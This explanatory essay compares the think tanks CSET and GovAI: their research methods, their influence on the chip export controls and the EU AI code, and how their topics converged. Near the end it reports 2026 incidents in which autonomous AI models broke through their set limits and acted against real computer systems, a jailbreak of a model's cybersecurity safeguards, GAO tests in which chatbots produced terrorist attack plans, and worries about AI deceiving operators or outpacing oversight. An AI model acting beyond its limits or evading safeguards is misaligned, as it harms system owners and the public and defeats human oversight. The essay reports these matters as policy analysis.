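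CSET also published some of the evidence against relying too heavily on chips. *AI and Compute* argued that developers could not keep increasing their use of computing power at the same rate. CSET researchers then surveyed more than 400 AI researchers and summarized the results as "the main resource is the human". CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, described this sort of work as a remedy for "groupthink" about computing power. If he was right, both export controls and GovAI's form of oversight would be weaker than their supporters hoped. But the warning now looks premature at best, because developers have since spent vastly more on computing power and got better models as a result.

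### Records at CSET, theory at GovAI

CSET's usual method was to collect records that nobody had put together before. By early 2022 it had about 65 datasets, including some 55 million patents and 240 million scholarly documents, and had commissioned 357 translations, mainly from Chinese. Its staff and contractors had spent more than 40,000 hours preparing and labeling data, equivalent to more than two years of full-time work by all nine of GovAI's core researchers in 2020.

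One of CSET's first uses of such records was to check an estimate, repeated in Washington, that China spent $70 billion a year on AI research. CSET's analysts could not find an exact figure, but they thought the estimate was probably about ten times too high. Their work shows that research on a rival's strength can make the rival look weaker.

Procurement records helped researchers find out what the Chinese military wanted from AI. Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy examined nearly 350 contracts for AI-related equipment that the military and state-owned defense companies awarded in 2020. CSET reports that they identified the main suppliers and found gaps in American export controls. In 2023 another CSET team compared American and Chinese military purchases. Contracts are good evidence because a buyer has committed money, but the most sensitive purchases are likely to be secret,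 and contracts provide little information about weapons that no one has ordered yet.

GovAI's researchers more often began with a theory. To study investment in conflicts, Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe built simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit flaws in software. In both models, more investment helped the attacker when investment was low and the defender when it was high.

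As a toy example, suppose a program has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender each have the same chance of finding any one of them. The attacker can use only the flaws that they find and the defender misses. If the chance is 10%, the attacker has 0.9 usable flaws on average. At 50% this rises to 2.5, but at 90% it falls back to 0.9 because the defender has fixed nearly everything. So if AI makes both sides better at finding flaws, it might help attackers at first and defenders later.

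Patent records could not have answered this question, because it concerns a level of investment not yet reached. The disadvantage is that real attackers and defenders rarely have equal skill, and a defender who finds a flaw may take months to fix it. CSET's cyber researchers stayed closer to existing systems. *Automating Cyber Attacks* (Buchanan, Bansemer and colleagues, 2020) is subtitled "Hype and Reality".

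Both centers ran surveys. GovAI asked machine-learning researchers when AI would outperform people, and asked 2,000 Americans what they thought of AI and whom they trusted to manage it. CSET's surveys were mostly about people the government might want to hire or keep. The center asked people who had recently finished AI PhDs in the United States where they wanted to work, and asked AI professionals in industry how they felt about working with the Pentagon.

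Much of GovAI's research led to proposals for rules or institutions. One example was the "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise to share a substantial part of their profits if these ever became extremely large. Toby Shevlane and Dafoe argued that publishing AI research may differ from publishing a software flaw, which often helps defenders because they can fix it. In 2020 GovAI also published on companies' use of patents and on a large AI conference's new requirement that researchers discuss how their work affects society. By July 2023 Markus Anderljung and others from GovAI and elsewhere were proposing safety standards for frontier models, a duty to register and report them, and ways to enforce the rules, possibly including licenses.

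Money probably explains part of this difference in method, but CSET could easily have afforded a few theorists. Its staff said it was founded partly on the premise that good policy requires an accurate picture of the technology as it is.

### Safety research at CSET

CSET also studied accidents. By the summer of 2021, Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner had written *AI Accidents: An Emerging Threat*, and Toner was explaining to a defense magazine how military AI could fail. Toner also wrote with Tim Rudner for a series on the basic concepts of AI safety. CSET's newsletter announced the fourth paper in that series, on specification, the problem of telling a machine-learning system what its designers really want. Dafoe's boat-racing example shows this problem, since the AI player's goal was badly specified.

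CSET also studied deliberate misuse earlier than most. In May 2021, eighteen months before ChatGPT appeared, Ben Buchanan and three colleagues published tests of whether GPT-3, then a leading language model, could write disinformation. It did so effectively on several tasks, especially when a person worked with it. That October CSET held a workshop on the subject with researchers from OpenAI and Stanford.

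CSET's Foundational Research Grants program overlapped more with GovAI's concerns. The program paid outside scientists to study how to protect AI systems from attackers, how to ensure increasingly general systems "operate as intended", and how outsiders could examine AI that companies keep private. It also held workshops for scientists and policymakers, including one on the risks of frontier AI that CSET ran with Google DeepMind in July 2023.

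AI safety was at first a small part of CSET's work. The early sample has no report mainly about accidents, and Toner wrote or co-wrote much of the safety research that followed. By 2023, the subject did not seem to depend on Toner's interests alone. CSET had five lines of research, and one of them, called Assessment, covered the failures of AI systems along with testing, standards and regulation. Mia Hoffmann and Heather Frase, for example, had proposed a way to define and classify the harms that AI causes.

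Most of this research was still about systems that people were already using or about to use. An unreliable targeting system, for example, is a safety problem that fits easily into national security. The possibility that a very capable system might deceive its operators fits less easily, and before 2024 CSET mostly left it to grantees and workshops. CSET did study accidents, but its founding focus on national security seems to have affected which ones its own staff studied.

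### China and war at GovAI

GovAI studied security from the beginning. Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) compared China's AI plans with its earlier technology policies. He considered the country's hardware, data and scientists separately, and built an index to compare its AI potential with that of other countries. Ding also translated Chinese writing on AI for a weekly newsletter, which had more than 6,000 subscribers by the end of 2019. CSET later did very similar work with a much larger staff.

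Ding, Toner and Zwetsloot wrote a 2018 article for *Foreign Affairs* that warned against treating AI as a zero-sum contest between two countries. That year, Dafoe listed Zwetsloot's reading course on AI and international security among GovAI's main research. Richard Danzig spoke in Oxford in 2019, and in January 2020 GovAI hosted a workshop with CNAS on AI and international stability. Cullen O'Keefe studied how national security concerns had affected decisions on monopolies in American history.

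These were hardly exceptions, since war between great powers was one of Dafoe's four routes to catastrophe. But their purpose differed from that of most security research. In *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, Ding and Dafoe ask when a good is important enough for a country's top leaders to worry about, a question CSET might well have asked too. But they hoped a clearer answer would draw policymakers away from the most unhelpful kinds of rivalry, whereas a typical security analyst would use it to choose which industries to protect.

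GovAI's researchers were also free to question the arguments behind their own field. In a 2020 interview, Garfinkel said that the classic case for expecting an AI catastrophe often relied on vague concepts and toy thought experiments, which he did not consider strong evidence. He still thought work on AI governance was valuable, and he later became GovAI's director.

The best evidence that an institution affects its researchers' choice of questions comes from people who worked at both kinds of think tank. In 2019 Zwetsloot wrote with Dafoe about how competition can push careful people into dangerous decisions. The same year, at CSET, he wrote about visas and the American AI workforce. Carrick Flynn worked with Dafoe and Bostrom on policy for superintelligent AI, then at CSET helped write a paper on whether having more data gives a country a military advantage. Both men may have joined CSET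 partly to study these topics, but their views of AI probably changed less than their research topics did.

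## How they reached governments

A researcher can influence a government most directly by taking a job in it. Officials draft rules, bring departments together and block each other's proposals. A witness before a legislative committee gets a few minutes to speak and then answers questions in public. Private briefings allow franker questions, but outsiders can rarely find out whether they changed anything.

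Think tanks also use less familiar routes, such as secondments, in which a researcher works inside a ministry for a while and usually returns. Governments sometimes ask outside experts to help draft a code or standard. A think tank can also advise AI companies on their own safety rules, which lawmakers may later make compulsory. CSET has mostly reached officials through jobs, testimony and briefings in Washington. GovAI has relied more on secondments, drafting and advising companies, chiefly in London and Brussels.

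### From CSET to the White House

Jason Matheny took three White House roles in March 2021, according to CSET's *Former IARPA head lands three new White House tech roles*. He became deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security, and took posts at the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council. The council matters most here because it prepares the president's decisions on security and settles disputes between departments.

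Several colleagues also went into government. Tarun Chhabra, a former senior fellow at CSET, became the council's senior director for technology and national security. Saif Khan, the center's chip specialist, joined as a director. Ben Buchanan stayed in the White House for all four years of the Biden administration, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ben Buchanan*, and became its special adviser on AI.

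Matheny hired Buchanan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow specialists from universities and similar institutions for hard-to-fill jobs. Borrowed specialists can keep their professorships. Khan also seems to have kept a university position, since ARLIS, a security research laboratory at the University of Maryland, listed him as a visiting professor while he served at the council. Senator Ted Cruz objected in 2024 that such arrangements let donors' interests into government, but Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

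Khan had the most varied career of the group. He worked in the White House. According to his biography at the Institute for Progress, the Washington think tank where he now works, he also advised the House committee on China and served as counselor to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department writes export rules.

### The October 2022 export controls

On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips, computers that contain them, and certain chipmaking equipment. The official notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), also covers other goods intended for a supercomputer or a chip factory. Companies could still apply for a license to sell to China, but officials would refuse by default.

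Many of these chips never pass through the United States. Nvidia, for example, designs its chips in California, but a Taiwanese company makes them. The government controlled their sale through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American law to goods made anywhere with American technology. The controls also barred American citizens and green card holders from supporting certain work in China without a license, according to *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* (Ambrose, 2022). Some firms had to stop parts of their Chinese business immediately.

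CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* calls the policy a landmark in US-China relations. The policy cut China off from Nvidia's two leading AI chips, the A100 and H100. Nvidia designed weaker versions for Chinese customers, and the Commerce Department banned those a year later.

### Did CSET's research shape the controls?

CSET's researchers had proposed something similar. Khan's first paper on the subject called for joint controls on one kind of chipmaking machine. *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020) extended the argument to chipmaking equipment in general. China was spending tens of billions of dollars on chip factories that needed equipment from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. If all three refused to sell it, the paper argued, China would find it nearly impossible to run advanced factories for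 the foreseeable future.

China would then have to keep importing its best chips, all of which came from American, Taiwanese and South Korean firms. Khan and Flynn wanted those countries to refuse only particular buyers and particular uses. A hospital in Shanghai, for example, might get its chips while a weapons laboratory would not. CSET's *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints* likewise proposes a bar on advanced equipment but only "targeted" controls on chips. The center expected equipment makers to lose revenue at first and recover it as the allies built new factories.

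The 2022 controls were different because they denied the best AI chips to nearly all Chinese customers, including hospitals. The United States also acted before its allies had agreed, and the Netherlands and Japan joined only in January 2023.

The equipment controls had large gaps. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, interviewer Jordan Schneider cites a chart showing that exports of chipmaking equipment doubled after the controls began. Buchanan replies that the government could have used the foreign direct product rule to ban the equipment outright, as it did with chips. So the government was strictest about AI chips, where CSET's published proposals had been mildest.

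Buchanan's account suggests why. Research in 2020 found that AI systems improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power, and GPT-3 appeared to confirm it that May. That summer, Buchanan wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that Americans should worry less about who had the most data and more about computing power. By the time he and his colleagues took office, they had a stronger reason to control the chips themselves than CSET's earlier papers had given. Their thinking had developed since those papers, and in government they could act on it.

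Other people had proposed controls. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) traces the policy to the first Trump administration, which restricted sales to China's Huawei in 2019. The restrictions had little effect at first because suppliers argued that goods made abroad were not American exports. In 2020 the administration used the foreign direct product rule against Huawei, and it also pressed the Netherlands to withhold its most advanced chipmaking machines from China. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended controls in 2021. Its research lead, Chris McGuire, later joined Buchanan's group at the White House.

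Gregory Allen, an adviser at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), told the same publication that CSET and the commission were the two most influential outside institutions in this debate. His opinion deserves some weight because he works for a rival think tank. But the two were not independent, since Matheny both directed CSET and sat on the commission.

It is also hard to tell whether the researchers persuaded their superiors or got their jobs because their superiors already agreed with them. The Wire China reports that the group already had instructions to begin work on equipment controls during President Biden's transition. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, backed them throughout. Biden told his staff to keep the controls narrow, but to "go for the jugular" in economic competition with China generally. China's military exercises around Taiwan in August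 2022 then made the controls seem more urgent. Matheny had left the White House that June, about four months before the announcement.

Different accounts call Sullivan, Chhabra and Buchanan architects of the policy. It may have had several architects, but people also tend to credit more contributors once a policy becomes famous.

The strongest evidence available is that the authors had worked out much of the argument before they took office. Buchanan remembers being told in a meeting that "Professor Buchanan" had worked out the theory, but that this was practice. He says the theory was indeed finished by 2020 and that the hard part was getting the departments to agree. An internal memo that relied on a CSET paper, or an official who said that CSET had changed his or her mind, would be better evidence, but neither is available.

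The technical details were hard too, even for a team with years of research behind it. Buchanan now thinks the 2022 controls should have used the measure of chip performance that the government adopted in 2023, which would presumably have covered Nvidia's weaker versions of its chips a year earlier. He also wishes the government had restricted high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, much sooner.

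Washington would probably have tightened controls on Chinese chipmaking without CSET, because the commission wanted it and both parties were hostile to China's technology companies. CSET's former staff probably had more effect on the controls' timing and their focus on computing power. They acted the month before ChatGPT's release, when few senior officials thought much about AI. CSET's influence came mostly from the people it had brought together, and its papers alone would probably have achieved much less.

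Buchanan says that officials justified the controls by pointing to uses such as nuclear weapons and codebreaking, and that the controls made sense even if AI never became much more powerful. This argument could persuade departments that had no interest in AI forecasts.

### GovAI's routes in London and Brussels

GovAI's nearest equivalent to Matheny is Jade Leung, who shared its project management in 2018. Leung is now the British prime minister's AI adviser and chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models. The second job involves her in the technical work that should inform such advice. No public record comparable to the one on the chip controls links her time at GovAI to a particular British decision.

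Some of GovAI's fellows and visiting scholars joined the same institute in 2025. Others took secondments to Britain's technology department or to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises mostly rich countries on policy. Two worked in the OECD's foresight unit. GovAI presents these placements as a way for young researchers to get policy experience. They also give a ministry some extra expertise, and the researcher returns knowing which questions officials have trouble answering.

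Markus Anderljung, GovAI's research director, had earlier been seconded to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government's work. He later helped write the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, but states many of these duties in general terms. For example, it requires these companies to assess and reduce serious risks, and the code gives details such as which risks to test for, how often, and what to do if a test goes badly. Companies can refuse to sign the code, but they must then show that they comply with the act in some other way.

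Anderljung was a vice-chair in the drafting of the part on systemic risk. Vice-chairs can have a lot of influence over details that politicians never read, but he was one of several drafters, and the EU had passed the act before the drafting began. Other GovAI staff gave the European Commission's research service their opinions on which models the act should cover. Alan Chan has started contributing to a second code, on telling people when they are dealing with an AI system.

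CSET seems to have had no comparable role in Europe, though in 2025 its biotechnology researchers advised officials from Singapore, Sweden, South Korea and Japan on risky biological research.

### Influence through AI companies

Dafoe is now Director of Frontier Safety and Governance at Google DeepMind, according to Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe*. The page also lists him as a GovAI board member, but GovAI's published list for the end of 2025 does not include him. Google DeepMind might become the laboratory he imagined in his 2018 agenda, and he can influence decisions there that no think tank could.

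GovAI also advises companies from outside. Many leading developers have safety frameworks, in which they set thresholds beyond which an AI system would be too dangerous and explain how they will stay below them. A company might commit, for instance, not to sell a model that could give real help with a biological weapon unless certain safeguards are in place. GovAI made advising on these frameworks a priority for 2025. Its researchers commented on companies' frameworks and explained them to policymakers.

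This advice can end up in law, so a suggestion that one company accepted in an early draft of its framework could later bind its competitors. A few companies write frameworks voluntarily, and others copy them. Legislators who want to regulate AI have few other models to work from, so they require every large developer to have a framework. California now requires large developers to publish one and follow it, and New York and the EU have their own requirements. GovAI expects much of its risk management work in 2026 to be about how companies can comply.

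People who help companies write their rules, and then help officials decide what good rules look like, may be too easily satisfied with what the companies already do. GovAI's published work offers some reassurance. Its researchers criticized frameworks that let a company weaken its safeguards when a competitor has released a similarly dangerous model, because several companies with this clause could lower their standards together. They also studied how outsiders could check whether a company keeps its promises. Readers cannot tell whether GovAI's private advice was equally critical.

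### What changed in January 2025

The second Trump administration soon closed the offices where former CSET staff had worked. In April 2025 the president fired David Feith, the National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security, and the administration later shut his directorate. In July the State Department closed its office for emerging technology. The bureau that runs export controls lost at least 30% of its policy and licensing staff. One former official, speaking to The Wire China, compared this to building "a nonproliferation regime with no physicists".

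In May 2025 the Trump administration withdrew the Biden administration's last major chip rule, which would have controlled AI chip sales worldwide. By August it was letting Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China in return for 15% of the revenue. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued his case directly to the president, a level of access no think tank had.

Khan and Buchanan continued to argue from outside government. Buchanan moved to Johns Hopkins University, and Khan worked at the Institute for Progress, which published reports in late 2025 on whether to sell China more advanced Nvidia chips. Khan told The Wire China that unlimited sales of even a weakened version of Nvidia's next chip would amount to canceling the policy.

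CSET's access to Congress lasted much better. In May 2025 Toner testified at a House Judiciary subcommittee hearing on trade secrets and recommended more security and transparency for advanced American AI. In July William Hannas, the former CIA analyst, testified to the Senate's small business committee about how China acquires foreign technology. Toner appeared before the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026, according to CSET.

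Some of this access came from research that Republicans wanted. CSET's analysts studied nearly 3,000 AI-related contracts to identify the companies that supply the Chinese military, and that autumn they held a conference based on the results. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, gave the main speech. CSET reports that the study informed congressional oversight of chip exports. The center had no allies in charge of the White House's technology policy, but it could still give Congress evidence for questioning that policy.

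In October 2025 CSET also launched an advisory board with six members: Alan Estevez, Joel Meyer, Lauren Bedula, Michael Brown, Michael Howard and Sarah Sewall. Estevez had run export controls at the Commerce Department when it issued the October 2022 rules, which CSET alumni had helped design. The board gave CSET advisers who understood government, though Estevez's best contacts had presumably left office with him.

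CSET also stayed in contact with civil servants and military officers. Its researchers advised military leaders on new technology, briefed national security agencies on biotechnology, and formally responded when the administration asked for information on skilled immigration. Owen Daniels, a senior analyst at CSET, found that the president's 2025 AI Action Plan included proposals CSET had made before. That doesn't prove that anyone took them from CSET, but even without allies among senior officials, CSET can still be useful to the people who carry out the plan.

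By mid-2026, the people in charge of AI policy at the White House had changed again. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that David Sacks had stepped back from daily work on it, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had gained influence. Lutnick had just imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. The article names no think tank among those shaping AI policy.

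CSET's researchers remained free to criticize the administration. Sam Bresnick, a CSET fellow in 2025, argued in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (June 2026) that Washington might be giving up a long-term lead in technology for short-term calm with Beijing. He published the paper outside CSET and in his own name.

In November the administration tightened one control with a Commerce Department rule meant to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely. Moolenaar welcomed the rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). According to Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting*, the rule gives Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards. Researchers at CSET and GovAI had written about this loophole in 2023. No public evidence links their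 papers to the rule, and so many people had complained about the loophole by 2026 that it would be hard to credit any of them.

### How GovAI adapted

The change of president affected GovAI much less, because its best contacts were in London and Brussels and it had little access in the United States to lose. It increased its American work in 2025, mostly by taking up questions the new administration was already asking. In its AI Action Plan, the administration told the Department of Labor to measure AI's effects on jobs, and GovAI's Sam Manning wrote about how the department could do it. He published the piece with the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank.

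His colleague Amelia Michael asked whether American companies were planning data centers in the United Arab Emirates because it was cheaper to build there. She estimated that a 100-megawatt center would cost about the same in total in either country, with cheaper energy but more expensive construction in the United States. If her estimates are right, the companies probably have other reasons for going to the Emirates, such as subsidies or protection against American delays.

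Neither study has much to do with human extinction. CSET had become known in Washington for answering practical questions of this kind, and GovAI seems to have concluded that it should answer some too. GovAI describes meetings and requests for advice, and lists the US Senate among its recent alumni destinations, but it reports no change in American policy as a result.

### The frame, the city or the person?

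The think tanks' founding concerns best explain their roles in the European code. GovAI's Anderljung had spent years on rules for very capable models, so he had more to contribute to a code on systemic risk than an expert on Chinese military contracts would have had. He did not get the role by living near the Commission, since GovAI has no office in Brussels. The Institute for Law and AI, which also began with catastrophic risk, contributed to the same code. Its director, Christoph Winter, was a legal adviser to the EU's AI Office on the code and testified before the European Parliament.

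Being in the capital explains more of GovAI's recent progress with the British and American governments. In April 2025 it moved its British office from Oxford to central London, where a minister can attend an event far more easily, and in November the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, spoke at one there. GovAI's American work also grew in the year it first ran a fellowship in Washington. Such events are routine for think tanks already based in that city. Less than three weeks after the October 2022 controls, Estevez explained them at the Center for a New American Security, as recorded in its *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022).

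Matheny's rise owes more to the personal standing he had built in government before CSET existed than to his views, since he shared many of the worries about catastrophe that motivated CSET's funder. Many people in Washington worked on national security, but very few could have gotten three White House jobs and hired a colleague.

Personal standing probably explains the most powerful access, but such access is easy to lose. Matheny's circle needed a president who would appoint them and an office to work in, and by the summer of 2025 they had neither. CSET's national security framing gave it more durable access, since members of Congress from both parties still wanted to know what China was doing. GovAI's knowledge of frontier AI rules was just as useful in Brussels, but in Washington it had to open an office and learn to answer different questions.

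## How far the two grew alike after 2023

By 2026, CSET and GovAI were writing about many of the same subjects, including bioterrorism, AI agents and what happens when AI systems begin to do AI research. They had also come to use many of the same words. They agreed most about dangers from terrorists and criminals, and much less about dangers from AI systems themselves.

### Topics

When CSET changed directors in 2025, it reviewed what it should work on and chose four priorities for 2026. It would study the American and Chinese technology sectors more closely, continue its work on how the United States can responsibly adopt AI for national security, and build a data project called ATLAS, which uses language models to spot new areas of scientific activity. It would also widen its work on the security and governance of frontier AI. The first three priorities extend what CSET was already doing,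 and the fourth brings it closer to GovAI.

CSET had prepared for the fourth with *When AI Builds AI*, its report on the 2025 workshop about automating AI research. The worry is that if AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, each generation could speed up the next, and progress could become too fast for people to oversee. The experts at the workshop disagreed strongly. The report records where they unexpectedly agreed and where they truly differed, and identifies further data that would help. It takes up one of GovAI's subjects and treats it in CSET's usual way, by asking what could be measured.

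*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, CSET's 2025 study of the companies that supply the Chinese military, stayed closer to the center's origins. "Military-civil fusion" is Beijing's policy of using civilian companies and laboratories for military ends. The suppliers included both newer vendors and traditional state-owned contractors, and CSET's Cole McFaul and Sam Bresnick concluded that the policy was "no longer an aspiration in Beijing". In 2026 CSET began a second series, on what the military was trying to buy. The first paper found a sustained interest in detecting American ships and satellites. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) cite this finding in *AI and the Future of National Security*, their survey of security practitioners.

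GovAI changed its range of subjects more than CSET did. Besides opening in Washington, it published research in 2025 on export promotion and the economics of AI. One team estimated that language models could directly affect 17% of the tasks done by an average American company's workforce, or 47% if companies partly built the models into their other software. For 2026, GovAI planned work on American competitiveness in developing and adopting AI, and on how states use AI, including for military purposes.

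| Subject | CSET's recent work | GovAI's recent work |
|---|---|---|
| AI doing AI research | Workshop and report | New research planned for 2026 |
| Bioterrorism | Essay on ways to counter it | Risk estimate and forecasting study |
| AI agents | Report on preparing for them | Proposals for technical systems to manage them |
| Jobs | Data tool on where AI and cyber workers train and find work | Estimates of how much work AI could affect |
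| Military use | Studies of Chinese contracts, advice to military leaders | New research planned for 2026 |
| Rules for frontier AI | Framework for comparing proposals | Advice on companies' safety frameworks, research on regulation |

Some of this overlap goes back to the founders' original plans, since Dafoe already worried about war between great powers and Matheny about technological accidents. GovAI's research on data centers and export promotion is newer, and it is hard to place in Dafoe's agenda except as part of the politics of competition.

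### Vocabulary

In 2018 Dafoe introduced GovAI's work by calling AI governance the most important global issue of the coming decades. Garfinkel's letter at the front of the 2025 report is much more restrained. He asks how decision-makers can make sure valuable AI systems "are developed quickly and adopted widely", and how they can protect the public from harms "ranging from economic dislocation to threats to national security". He does not mention extinction. Two of the open questions he lists could have come from CSET: how American and Chinese AI companies compare, and whether AI is making any form of terrorism easier.

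GovAI still uses the older language, though. In November 2026 it was featuring research on an "intelligence explosion", which would compress years of progress into months and create urgent problems of oversight and control. It was also featuring a survey of 185 officials, most of whom used AI daily for routine tasks.

CSET also borrowed words. William Hannas's team, which watches Chinese technology, reported that China is aggressively pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that few security analysts would have used in a government briefing in 2019. Three other CSET researchers opposed a proposed federal ban on state AI laws, arguing that it would stifle American innovation and even endanger national security. Many people who worry about catastrophe would welcome their conclusion, but a senator who cares only about competition could accept their reasons. CSET also called its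 first spring symposium "How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition", which sounds more like the Special Competitive Studies Project than CSET's own neutral mission statement.

The term "loss of control" has spread furthest. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety group Apollo Research, note that it now appears in a California law, the EU's code of practice and a Senate bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. They present loss of control as a threat to both national security and society. By October 2026 the White House had adopted a grander term, "super intelligence". Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, reports that the new body has no statutory authority.

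Shared terms make it easier for two groups to meet, but they can also hide a disagreement. "AI security" can mean stopping a Chinese spy from stealing a model, stopping a terrorist from using it, or stopping the model itself from breaking into other computers, so someone who funds an AI security program may get work on any of the three.

### GovAI's bioterrorism estimate

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which Luca Righetti published in December 2025, is the best example of GovAI describing a catastrophe in terms a security official would use. Several AI companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. A test might show that people with a chatbot complete more of the laboratory steps than people without one, but an official would want to know how many more attacks to expect. Righetti built a simple model to estimate that increase from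 the test results.

Righetti looked at lone attackers, about whom experts disagree most. A lone attacker needs both the wish to start an epidemic and the skill to do it, and very few people have ever had both. AI could give the skill to more people, some of whom might already have the wish, even if it doesn't make anyone more murderous. To quantify this, Righetti used historical cases, experts' judgments and reference-class forecasting, which starts from how often similar events have happened.

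Righetti estimates that the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. This estimate depends on AI raising by 10 percentage points the share of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering who could synthesize a virus as complex as influenza, and on AI also enabling them to draw up a worrying plan of attack.

This would raise the expected frequency of such an epidemic from about once in 670 years to about once a century, and the chance of at least one in ten years from about 1.5% to nearly 10%.

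Righetti equates the increase with 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. This is an average over many possible years, in nearly all of which nobody would die. Since the probability rises by 0.85 percentage points, the estimate implies that an average epidemic of this kind would kill about 1.4 million people (12,000 ÷ 0.0085). If it killed a tenth as many, the additional expected deaths would fall to 1,200 a year.

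He also values the harm at about $100 billion a year, or a little over $8 million per death. That is roughly the figure American regulators use when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. An official can compare the total with the cost of measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or stockpiling vaccines.

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) reviewed the work and arrived at similar medians. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, but they were all highly uncertain, and because they read the same report, they may share its mistakes. The damage would be greater if AI or other tools helped attackers find new viruses, and much smaller with good safeguards. The estimate also assumes a 10-point increase in skill, so someone who thinks AI has increased it by one point can accept Righetti's method and worry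 much less.

Other evidence suggests the assumptions are at least worth taking seriously. In a separate forecasting study, GovAI's researchers found that language models had already passed thresholds that experts had not expected them to reach until after 2030. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tested chatbots. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reports that the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok did not stop the GAO's investigators from developing detailed plans. That supports something like Righetti's second assumption, though making the virus is a separate and probably harder problem.

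An official could do more with Righetti's estimate than with the 1 in 80 chance of disaster implied by Dafoe's survey figures, because it specifies an attacker and a method and doesn't depend on believing in superintelligence. But it covers a different danger. A lone terrorist was not one of Dafoe's four sources of catastrophe, and an epidemic that killed 1.4 million people, though terrible, would not threaten humanity's survival. A policy aimed at Righetti's attacker might therefore do nothing about the machine Dafoe feared.

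### Threat models

The two centers' threat models, their accounts of who causes harm and how, have grown most alike on deliberate misuse. GovAI set up a threat modeling team in 2025 and planned to publish studies of AI-assisted attacks on the electrical grid, new computer worms, and chemical and explosive attacks. CSET's biotechnology researchers wrote about countering bioterrorism in the same year, and its cyber team analyzed what Anthropic had described as the first AI-orchestrated hacking campaign, by Chinese hackers. Terrorists and foreign hackers are relevant to both national security and catastrophic risk, so both centers could study them without changing their approach.

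The two differ more about very capable AI. GovAI's featured work on an intelligence explosion is about whether anyone could still oversee research that moved so fast. Hannas and his colleague Huey-Meei Chang worry that Western observers see large statistical models, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, as China's only path to AGI, when Chinese researchers are seriously pursuing several others. GovAI thinks the government most needs to know what is happening inside the leading laboratories, most of which are American. Hannas and Chang want it to look harder at less famous laboratories in China. Both could be right, but an agency with few analysts would have to decide how many to assign to each.

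Several incidents that became public in July and August 2026 made loss of control easier for security analysts to study. In these incidents, AI models working with some autonomy broke through the limits set for them and acted against real computer systems. In *Out of Bounds*, a commentary for the security think tank CSIS, Mehta (2026) used the best known of them, a cyber incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, to argue that both the laboratories' security practices and the government's oversight had deep flaws. Mehta could analyze the breach like any other serious hack, without first settling a philosophical argument about machine goals.

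### Governments changed their language and their actions

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. That June, the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Researchers who wanted either body to use their work now had a reason to talk about security to the British institute, or about standards and innovation to the American center. GovAI's 2025 report uses the British institute's old name when describing its founding and the new name when describing its present work.

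A government may still be interested in catastrophic risk after renaming its AI safety organization, but its attention may not be steady. *Another AI Leader In The Trump Admin Has Quit* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the head of the Trump administration's AI safety and security organization quit in July 2026 after three months in the job.

A month earlier, the administration had restricted access to AI models in a way that many advocates of AI safety had only imagined. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a license to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person. Fortune (2026) reported that this included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. To be sure of complying, Anthropic turned both models off for every customer, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access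 After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Its other models stayed available, and the public regained access to Fable 5 on June 30.

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the safeguards at issue limited Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities. Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found the method, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary about it. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written evidence.

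Lutnick used export controls, as the Biden administration had done with chips. Under the "deemed export" rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as sending it abroad. It is unclear whether this applies to a chatbot, since the software stays on American servers while the foreigner uses it. One of Anthropic's customers sued on June 23, arguing that the government had no such power.

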